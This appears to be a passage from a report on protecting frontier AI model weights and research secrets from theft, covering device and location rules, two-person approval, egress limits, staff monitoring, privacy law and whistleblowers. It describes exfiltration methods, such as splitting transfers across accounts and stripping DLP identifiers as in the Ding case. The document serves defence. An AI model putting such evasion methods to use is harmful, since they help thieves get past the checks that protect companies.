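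Agents that employees connect to their accounts may never run on their laptops. Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, was breached through such an agent in 2026. An employee had used a work Google account to sign up for an AI office assistant from Context.ai, a small company. In *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai wrote that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. The assistant then held an OAuth token, which lets one service use an account at another without the password.

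An attacker broke into Context.ai's systems and took such tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables, except those marked as sensitive. Trend Micro dates the first use of the token to March, and Vercel published its first notice on 19 April. One customer said that OpenAI had warned on 10 April of a leaked key, though Trend Micro notes that this has a single source.

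None of the five device options would have prevented this, because the token was on Context.ai's servers. Hardware keys and bound cookies would not have helped either, since the attacker didn't need to log in or copy anything from a browser. Vercel could have let staff connect only approved apps to their work accounts. The company still has to choose the permissions for an approved agent. For example, an assistant that prepares slides doesn't need to read all of someone's email.

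## Deciding where model weights can be reached from

An infected laptop does far less damage if nobody can use it to copy a model. A company has to decide what each employee may do with the weights, and from where. "Access to the weights" can refer to three different permissions: using a model through an interface, running experiments on its weights, and copying them. A single rule for all three will be too strict for most staff or too loose for a few.

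### Using, experimenting and copying

Most staff only need to use the model through the same kind of interface as customers. That is enough to write code with the model's help, build products, and run most tests of what the model knows or refuses to do. An attacker who hijacks such a session can query the model, perhaps even an unreleased one, but can't download its weights. The attacker could still collect a huge number of answers and train an imitation on them, so RAND recommends watching for unusual volumes of queries.

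Some researchers need to run code that works with the weights themselves. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights through further training, and interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its answers by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. In both cases the weights can stay on the servers, and usually only a result, such as a chart or a test score, has to leave.

A company copies the whole file much less often, when it sets up a new data centre or needs more servers to run the model for customers. It can leave this work to a few infrastructure staff.

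Companies that let people experiment with a model can easily make the mistake of letting them copy its weights too, because a program that can read every weight can also write them all to a file. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and interpretability research fails the SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights.

One of the three ways RAND accepts for running experiments at SL3 is for the company to offer only functions that its security team has checked. For fine-tuning, a researcher could send inputs to the model, receive the output of its last layer, send back the error in that output, and learn how the error depends on the inputs, all without reading a weight. Checking these functions is harder than it looks, because even one that returns a single weight per call lets an attacker extract the weights by calling it a trillion times.

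The company can also let researchers run any code they like next to the weights and cap how much output comes back. Or it can have them work in a room with an isolated computer, where they can do anything with the weights but can't bring in or take out electronic storage. Anthropic's policy log (2026) includes a similar plan from October 2024 for research tools that don't give direct access to the weights.

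| Permission | Typical work | What a remote attacker gets from a hijacked session | People allowed at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Coding, product work, most testing | Answers from the model | No fixed number |
| Experiment with capped output | Fine-tuning, much interpretability research | Small amounts of data | 100 |
| Experiment in an isolated room | Work that needs unrestricted output | Nothing, since there is no remote session | 50 |
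| Copy | New data centres, extra production servers | Potentially the whole model | 20 |

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Much of the dispute goes away if the company separates permission to use the weights from permission to copy them, because researchers may be able to do nearly all their useful work without copying the weights.

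### How the location rules tighten

At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops. Staff may still work from home, connecting through the internal network or a VPN. They touch a hardware key for every sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last touch. The company records each action in a log that nobody can edit. Researchers may copy weights from one server to another, but the company has to prevent or search for copies in places the rules don't allow. These measures protect the weights if a thief takes a laptop from a hotel room, but they do much less against an attacker who controls the laptop while its owner is logged in.

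SL3 therefore narrows what a remote session can do. The company stores the weights in a few central places, and researchers can't make another copy. They can reach the weights only through the restricted methods described above, and their permissions expire unless renewed. Security staff also inspect samples of the traffic. A researcher at home can still submit an experiment and read the result, and has to come in only to use the isolated room.

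At SL4, the weights move to a physically separate installation. Every connection to it runs through special-purpose hardware that handles a few simple requests and can't run other programs. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the installation. RAND's SL4 rules for weights don't specify where staff must be when they send those requests.

The rule about approved locations comes from RAND's other scale, which covers algorithmic insights. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote access to systems containing insights only from a small set of fixed offices that meet the company's physical, network and monitoring requirements. This excludes hotels and shared workspaces, even if the VPN works there. It also seems to exclude homes, since the rule refers to office locations. "Remote" at this level would mean, for example, a researcher in the company's London office working on a system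 in California.

ISL5 bans remote work on insights, including work by anyone who administers the systems that hold them. RAND's SL5 for weights is nearly as strict. It requires the weights to be kept on an isolated network, allows outside connections only for uses critical to production, and requires everyone else to work in person and never alone.

The difference matters to a company that wants the top level for weights but a lower one for insights. Its researchers could still read papers, discuss designs and write code at home, but would have to come in to run that code on the weights. Under ISL5 they would have to do nearly all their research on company premises.

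Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier company can work this way, and in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. The SL5 Task Force is trying to change that. It has more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its co-lead, Thiergart (2025), described the goal in *Security* as giving US AI companies the option of SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. The group published a first version of its standard in May 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, argue that frontier AI needs data-centre security standards designed with productivity in mind. This is sensible because researchers will look for ways round a secure system they can barely use. How much research people can do in a facility built to the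 standard won't be known until one is operating.

### Two-person authorisation

An attacker who has taken over one employee's laptop should not be able to copy the weights using that employee's access alone. RAND's SL3 rules require at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

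Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar system for anyone who needs access to model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Suppose that 20 people can make or approve such requests, and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their laptop. If the risks are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least one laptop is about 18%. The chance of getting at least two is

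1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19

or about 1.7%. The second approval makes this attack roughly eleven times less likely to be possible. A poisoned software package that reaches all 20 laptops together would wipe out most of that benefit.

Attackers may also try to bypass the second person's approval. RAND warns about emergency options that force a change through, and about files that staff can edit directly, outside the approval system. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Otherwise an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose and approve a change while those employees sleep.

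The second person also needs to be able to check the request independently, as the Bybit theft showed. A company that accepts requests from home could require the approver to be in the office, on a machine that never leaves it. The approver should call the colleague who made the request before agreeing to anything unusual. This takes a few minutes per request, which is acceptable for copying weights but would be too disruptive for every small experiment.

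### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works for weights because they are so large. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries that in about 22 hours, so an attacker could copy the whole model within a weekend.

If a company caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte (GB) a day, copying 1,000 GB of model weights takes 1,000 days. But if each account has its own cap, an attacker with 50 accounts can take 50 GB a day and finish in 20 days. The company therefore has to apply one cap to all accounts together and enforce it where data leaves the protected systems.

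It is easy to set quotas for individual researchers that add up to more than the total limit, as RAND's own example for SL3 does. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts, and a total output per year below about 1% of the size of the weights, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty accounts using their full quotas at a steady rate would pass that yearly total in about six days. A company has to set the total first and divide it among the researchers.

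The attacker may not need the full terabyte either. A version that stores each weight in 4 bits is half the size and still performs decently. Many models also consist partly of "experts", sections that work on only some of the text, and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

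| What the attacker copies from a 1 TB model | Shared cap of 1 GB a day | 50 separate caps of 1 GB a day | Shared cap of 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (1,000 GB) | 1,000 days | 20 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version (500 GB) | 500 days | 10 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version (125 GB) | 125 days | 2.5 days | 2.5 years |
| A tenth of the full size (100 GB) | 100 days | 2 days | 2 years |

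The last column uses the cap RAND suggests at SL4. At that level, the company enforces the cap in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more. Software limits can fail if an attacker takes over the machine that applies them.

A cap on outbound data only slows theft, so its value depends on how quickly the company notices the intruder. Spies and North Korean IT workers went unnoticed for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases. In that time, an attacker could copy almost a quarter of the 4-bit version at 1 GB a day, or about 17 GB at 5% a year. A cap of 1 GB a day is therefore probably too high for a model of this size if spies are the concern.

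The cap also makes theft easier to notice. An attacker who uses the whole allowance leaves none for the researchers, who will complain when their results stop arriving. The attacker could take only a tenth of the allowance to avoid notice, but the theft would then take ten times as long.

Egress limits, which cap outgoing data, are hardest to apply where a model serves customers. At roughly four bytes per token, a cap of 50 GB a year allows about 12.5 billion tokens, or some 34,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each. That is far too few for a popular chatbot, which helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

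Both views are easier to understand if the company treats research and customer traffic separately. Researchers can often manage with small outputs. For customers, the company can allow only the model's text to leave and check it for unreadable output, which might be disguised weights. RAND would eventually like to seal production models inside tamper-proof devices that return a model's answers but cannot release its weights. In 2024 it knew of no such device for AI models.

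At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, far more than the SL4 cap would allow for a 1 TB model. SL5 also requires several people to review and approve each transfer, so it doesn't rely on the volume limit alone.

None of this protects algorithmic insights. A training recipe of 10 kilobytes would pass through a steady cap of 1 GB a day in less than a second. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, another of RAND's examples, it would take 90 seconds. A cap low enough to stop the recipe would also stop researchers from receiving a page of results.

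### Anthropic's limits and the attackers they left out

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and more experimental than most of its other new security measures for that model. To set them up, it had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It gave no figure for the limits.

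The company planned to lower them until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, which would be close to RAND's SL5 rule on storage.

The limits were part of the ASL-3 security standard, which covered criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and ordinary insiders, as well as untargeted attacks by states. It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm such attackers could already do. That argument makes sense for weapons, which were the standard's main concern, but a government might also steal a model to catch up commercially or to spy.

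Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders. The word is misleading because it covered anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. According to its policy log, Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The standard therefore didn't promise to protect the weights from the employees best placed to steal them. It did cover criminals who take over such an employee's laptop, since Anthropic listed attacks on employee devices among the threats it had to address. In its announcement, Anthropic promised further work on egress limits and sophisticated insiders.

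The policy behind the standard has changed a great deal since. Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, mainly covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with notes on the old levels in an appendix.

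Anthropic probably still uses egress limits, because it planned in 2025 to tighten them, but that plan is weak evidence of what it does now. The 2025 list of excluded attackers is no better evidence of whom the company is now trying to stop. A customer or regulator would have to ask whether the limits are still in place, which attackers they are meant to withstand, and how long it would take to copy out all of a model's weights under them.

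### The case for on-site-only access

Under an on-site-only rule, the systems that hold the weights accept connections only from secured company premises. Because they have no remote login, a password or session token stolen from a home computer is useless against them, and so is a compromised home router. A fraudulent worker whose laptop sits in an accomplice's house would have to come to the premises in person.

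The rule also lets the company concentrate its guards, searches and monitoring on a few rooms. In a room without electronic storage, people could carry out only what they remember or write down. A terabyte printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages.

Governments have long kept secrets in buildings with similar rules, and RAND lists some of the published failures. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, "the most damaging spy in Bureau history", said he spied on the FBI purely for money. A rule about location could not stop either of them, or Pho, the NSA developer who took files home, because all three had permission to be where the secrets were.

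These cases are more worrying for insights than for weights. A spy can remember a training method, or leave with it written on a sheet of paper, but has to get a terabyte of weights past everyone else in the room. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone. Any storage device that leaves the isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and several people must approve its removal.

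Working in the same building may also help colleagues notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This gives some support for in-person work, though in most cases nobody was known to have noticed anything.

Hidden devices are a serious problem for on-site-only access. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a single card smuggled past the guards bypasses the egress limit. The recorder that prosecutors say an engineer hid at OpenAI would have been just as useful to a spy under an on-site-only rule.

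RAND recommends searching for devices and making them harder to use. At SL3, it calls for a thorough sweep of the premises about once a month. At ISL4, guards may check bags and clothing when people leave secure areas. Guards will miss some small objects, so removing the computers' USB ports and wireless parts is probably more reliable. A smuggled card would then have nothing to connect to.

Office computers can also be infected. The malware that reached two OpenAI employees through a software package would have worked equally well at the company's headquarters. If office laptops can reach both the internet and the weights, allowing access only on-site achieves little, because an attacker can control an infected laptop from anywhere. The computers that reach the weights need to be separate and offline.

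Even an isolated network may not keep out a determined state. Attackers got the Stuxnet malware into Iran's isolated nuclear facility at Natanz on a USB device. According to a Yahoo News investigation that RAND cites, they set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside, and attacked five suppliers first.

The Stuxnet attack on Natanz shows that isolation can fail, but also that it makes the attacker's work much harder. Stuxnet was built to cause damage, so the attackers mainly needed to get a small program in. Someone stealing weights has to get a program in and then bring a very large file out, so isolation should work better against theft of weights than against sabotage.

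These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because governments rarely publish the thefts that their secure buildings prevented, and some successful spies are presumably still unknown. The experts in RAND's 2026 study disagreed about the value of soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Their different experience may explain much of this disagreement, since companies that mostly defend against criminals seldom face attackers who eavesdrop through windows.

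### Emergencies at night

If a model fails at three in the morning, an engineer with remote access can start working on it within minutes. Under an on-site-only rule, the engineer has to drive in while customers wait or an expensive training run stands idle.

RAND accepts this drawback at the top levels. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions during outages and suggest that some staff might have to live on or next to the site. An emergency exception would give attackers a reason to cause an emergency, since someone who can crash the system could then wait for the company to open the remote connection.

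A less drastic solution is to keep engineers on site around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If nobody may work alone, the company needs at least nine people, and more to cover holidays and illness. A frontier company can afford this at one site, but the expense grows with each additional site. The people on shift also won't always include the one who understands the fault.

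The company can also let engineers do a few safe things from home. A connection that only sends data out could give them temperature readings and error messages. A separate control could let two people shut the system down or restart the last approved version, without letting either read the weights or change the code. This would deal with many faults until somebody arrives. An attacker who gained the control could cause an outage, but could not use it to steal the model.

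Copying the weights is the best place to start with an on-site-only rule, because few people do it, the company can nearly always schedule it for working hours, and most night-time emergencies don't require a new copy. The rule can extend to unrestricted experiments once there is a suitable room. Staff who only use the model can keep doing so from managed laptops at home. Extending the rule to insights would affect almost every researcher every day, with much larger effects on output and hiring, so a company should have a specific state attacker in mind before it goes that far.

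## Monitoring staff devices, and the limits privacy sets

Rules about devices and locations do little against an employee, or an intruder posing as one, who misuses access that the company has granted. Monitoring gives the company a chance to notice the misuse, but it also records what thousands of honest people do all day, often in their own homes.

### What each kind of monitoring can detect

| Method | RAND level | What it records | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
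|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection and response (EDR) | ISL1 | Programs that run, files they change, addresses they contact | Malware and common hacking tools | Someone copying files with ordinary programs |
| Data-loss prevention (DLP) | ISL3 | Uploads, emails, printing, copies to other devices | Labelled or recognisable files leaving | Files whose labels someone has removed; photographs of a screen |
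| User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) | ISL3 | Each person's usual hours, systems and volumes of data | Sudden changes, such as a jump in downloads | Slow theft; an intruder who imitates the user |
| Recording of administrators' sessions | ISL3 | Commands, and sometimes the screen | What an administrator did, after the event | Anything nobody reviews |
| Insider-risk surveillance | ISL4 | Building entry, travel, unusual meetings, messages | Patterns that no single system would show | Conversations outside work |

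Behaviour models need the most care. They learn what is normal for each person from past activity, so theft already under way when they start learning looks normal. An intruder can also avoid detection by staying within the employee's habits, as the LastPass thief did until one unusual command set off an alert. Session recordings show whatever was on the screen, including passwords and research, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the systems they cover.

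Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, at ISL4, a security team combine building-entry logs, records of trips to high-risk places, and the content of messages and their metadata (who wrote to whom, and when). Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would also have to report any relationship that might expose them to coercion. People in powerful roles would take compulsory holidays so that their stand-ins could spot misuse. The company might also give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe to see which one leaks.

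### How Linwei Ding got past Google's monitoring

Google already had several of these systems when Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on the software for its AI data centres, took its trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged file transfers, ran a DLP system and required two-factor login. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in from.

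Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from his company laptop to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the documents' contents into Apple's Notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those instead of the originals. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified at trial that this removed the author identifiers and folder names that the DLP software looked for, according to The Wire China.

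Software that compared the text itself with Google's documents might have caught some of this, but the stolen material also included 4,374 screenshots. RAND's ISL4 list has a stronger measure, in which the operating system tags a sensitive file and everything derived from it, and blocks writes of tagged data to unapproved destinations. Google could more easily have blocked uploads from company laptops to personal cloud accounts, which doesn't require judging what a file contains.

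Ding was also secretly working for a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and was there again in December 2023. On the 4th, 6th and 8th of that month, an intern scanned his badge at a Google building in California. The scans made him look present to anyone who checked attendance, but they should also have made him easier to catch, because Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was meant to report conflicts such as a badge scan in California and a login from China on the same day. The Wire China found that Google never flagged the conflict.

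The intern told the court that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023. The attendance rule had apparently led staff to falsify a log that the security team relied on. Companies that use badge data for security should be cautious about also using it to discipline people for working at home.

Google did notice when Ding, while in China, uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. An investigator spoke to him by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, and saw that he was in a dark room. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case. The earlier uploads were in Google's logs, and the investigator would have found them by searching the laptop's history. Such a search should be routine whenever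 someone uploads confidential files to a private account.

Three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Google searched the laptop's history and checked the camera footage of the badge scans only after this tip. By then, 587 days had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google cut off his network access within about an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning, after he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. The central logs survived, so the monitoring still provided evidence, though it was much less useful for detecting the uploads as they happened.

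In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret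 theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This should worry defenders, because the theft still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with far more monitoring than most. A trained spy would presumably be more careful than Ding, who pitched the stolen work on a stage.

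### Why most alarms are false

Google's security staff told the court that they had to search about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity from one system, and six million uploads and downloads a day from another. If the second system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those transfers, it would raise 6,000 false alarms a day.

Suppose a company does much better, and its software wrongly flags only 0.1% of employees on any given day. With 5,000 staff and 250 working days, that makes

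5,000 × 250 × 0.001 = 1,250

false alarms a year. If attackers compromise three employees' accounts or devices in the same year, and the software catches all three, about one alarm in 400 is real. The software is right about innocent people 99.9% of the time, and its alarms are still nearly always wrong, because real compromises are so rare.

The company can handle the workload, since five alarms a day at half an hour each take up about a third of one analyst's time. But an analyst who has dismissed 400 alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. False alarms also affect the employees flagged, because each one may lead to a stranger reading their files. If false alarms fall on staff at random, 22% of employees will trigger at least one in a year.

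Requiring a second signal before investigating helps a great deal if the two signals have different causes. Suppose the second signal also wrongly flags 0.1% of people a day and catches four in five real compromises. If the errors are independent, the company gets about one false alarm a year. But errors are rarely independent. For example, an engineer who flies to a conference logs in from a new place, at odd hours, and downloads papers for the flight. If the second signal goes off in a tenth of the cases where the first was wrong, 125 false alarms a year remain.

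The company can also monitor fewer employees. In the table, 200 employees are assumed to have the most valuable access and to attract two of the three attacks.

| Design | False alarms a year | Real compromises caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 5,000 staff | 1,250 | 3 | 1 in 418 |
| Two independent signals, 5,000 staff | 1.25 | 2.4 | 2 in 3 |
| Two overlapping signals, 5,000 staff | 125 | 2.4 | 1 in 53 |
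| One signal, 200 staff | 50 | 2 | 1 in 26 |
| Two overlapping signals, 200 staff | 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |

Narrowing the group makes alarms more reliable only because attackers are more likely to target those 200 people. If the three compromises fell on staff at random, the company would still get 50 false alarms from the smaller group but would catch a compromise in it only about once in eight years. One alarm in 418 would still be real.

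Both changes also leave some attacks undetected. The design in the last row catches barely half of the three compromises, and it would not cover an ordinary programmer whose account can be used to reach most of the company's code. That may be acceptable if EDR still covers every laptop and only the detailed behaviour models are limited to the 200.

### Monitoring that reaches into the home

The camera or microphone on a laptop used at home can record an employee's partner or children, who never agreed to be monitored. A VPN that carries all of the laptop's traffic can give the employer a list of every site the employee visits, including a clinic's or a union's. If the company decrypts web traffic to look for stolen files, it may also be able to read private email and bank pages.

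Employers use many of these capabilities. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) reports that employers have tools that track locations and give access to the cameras on company phones and laptops. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some of the most common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside firms without clearly disclosing it. An AI company should also treat that as a security problem, because a caller posing as the IT department could use a list of its staff and their contact details.

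A remote employee of Sutherland Healthcare Solutions alleges in a New Jersey lawsuit that the company fired her for objecting to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Photographs could in principle help catch a North Korean worker using somebody else's identity, but an occasional live video call would do much the same and be far less intrusive. Neither method would catch an accomplice willing to sit in front of the camera.

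In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would record what its staff typed and clicked to train its AI models, rather than for security. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against it, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request.

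Meta said the data was "not used for any other purpose". Employees had to take this on trust, and a later manager could want the same records for performance reviews or leak investigations. The log would also be valuable to a spy because, if it covers researchers, it could hold passwords, unfinished code and descriptions of new training methods in one place. A company that collects keystrokes for any reason must therefore guard them as closely as its research.

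### What European and British law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all monitoring of staff. Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company has to tell staff what it collects, collect no more than it needs, and assess the risks in writing before starting any monitoring that is likely to be highly intrusive. It can rarely rely on consent, because an employee who fears for their job can't freely refuse. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

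The leading case on private messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and fired him for private use of company equipment. The company had banned such use but had not warned him that it might read his messages, and the court found by 11 votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy.

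The judges listed what national courts should check, including whether staff had notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A record that a laptop sent 66 files to a private account is much easier to defend on this test than a copy of everything its owner typed. Employers can still read messages under the ruling, but they need a stronger reason.

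Regulators have fined companies for monitoring that some vendors sell as routine. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for using software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted minutes without typing or mouse movement as idle time. The company also filmed staff continuously with sound. A year earlier, the same authority had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over scanners that timed workers' pauses. Both cases mainly concerned productivity, which is a weaker justification for monitoring than protecting secrets.

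In 2025, Italy's regulator fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000, partly because it had kept logs of its employees' web browsing for a year. Security teams often want to keep logs that long, and Google needed records more than a year old to find Ding's first uploads. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff. If an AI company's German office has a works council, the company may have to negotiate with it before installing a behaviour model there.

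The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR and is also subject to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office published guidance reminding employers that people expect more privacy at home than in an office, and that monitoring them at home may capture family life. In a survey the regulator commissioned, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. In 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance, because staff could have used cards instead. RAND recommends biometric checks at ISL4, but only for high-risk zones, and a company could justify those checks far more easily than scans at every door.

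### New York, California and US labour law

US federal law gives employers much more freedom to monitor their own systems, especially with employees' consent. Most limits come from state law. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to notify new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice. The penalty for a first violation is up to $500. The law exempts systems that manage the volume or type of traffic solely to maintain or protect the network and don't target a particular person. A New York employer can therefore monitor almost anything on its own computers once it has given notice.

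California's privacy law is stricter. Since 2023, it has given employees of larger businesses the right to know what data their employer collects, and to see, correct and in some cases delete it. Since January 2026, businesses must also do a risk assessment when they use automated systems to judge traits such as reliability or performance from systematic observation of employees. A behaviour model that gives each employee a risk score could well fall under this rule, even if the company built it only to detect theft.

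*Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that California recently passed four laws on automation at work, including SB 947. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes other state legislatures trying to catch up with AI-driven surveillance. A company with staff in several places will probably find it simpler to apply the strictest notice and assessment rules everywhere than to keep a separate policy for each office.

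The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union. An employer may not spy on such activity or give the impression that it does. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. An acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, but the ban on spying long predates it and remains in force.

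A petition like the one at Meta would probably count as protected activity, and security software can easily detect it. A burst of messages among people who don't normally work together, followed by downloads of a staff list, looks much the same whether they are planning to steal data or form a union. In December 2020, lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of unlawfully monitoring employees who were organising, some of whom it had fired. Google said it dismissed them for serious breaches of its data security policies. Whoever reviews alerts therefore needs to know labour law, and should close a case as soon as it proves to be about organising.

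### Whistleblowers

Monitoring that lets a company find every leak would also let it identify every whistleblower. The five people who told Reuters about OpenAI's security shared inside knowledge with an outsider, which is the same behaviour an insider-risk programme is designed to detect in spies. They complained that security was too weak. If monitoring had deterred them from speaking, the public would know less about a weakness that outsiders have since shown to be real.

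RAND lists whistleblower protection at ISL2, two levels before surveillance of messages and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want staff to be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This order is sensible because a colleague who trusted the reporting channel might have mentioned that Ding had someone scan his badge while he was away. But the measure as RAND describes it covers security concerns, and an employee may have something else to report, such as a dangerous model or a misleading public statement.

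US law gives whistleblowers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, which excludes many engineers. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither law gives general protection to someone who talks to a journalist.

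An anonymous reporting channel offers little protection if the company's laptops log who opened it and when. The company should run the channel through an outside provider, exclude its address from monitoring and tell staff to use a private phone. It should also bar the insider-risk team from trying to identify people who use it. The altered training recipes that RAND suggests for tracing leaks need a similar limit, because an altered recipe sent to a regulator would identify the sender.

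### Whether people behave better when watched

Most research concerns monitoring for productivity. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people in total. It measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, effectively zero. For stress it was 0.11, so monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. This average effect is small, but it can hide a large effect on some people. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

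Rule-breaking matters more here. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found slightly more harmful behaviour at work, such as theft or deliberate slowness, among monitored staff (a correlation of 0.09). This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the behaviour, since employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave.

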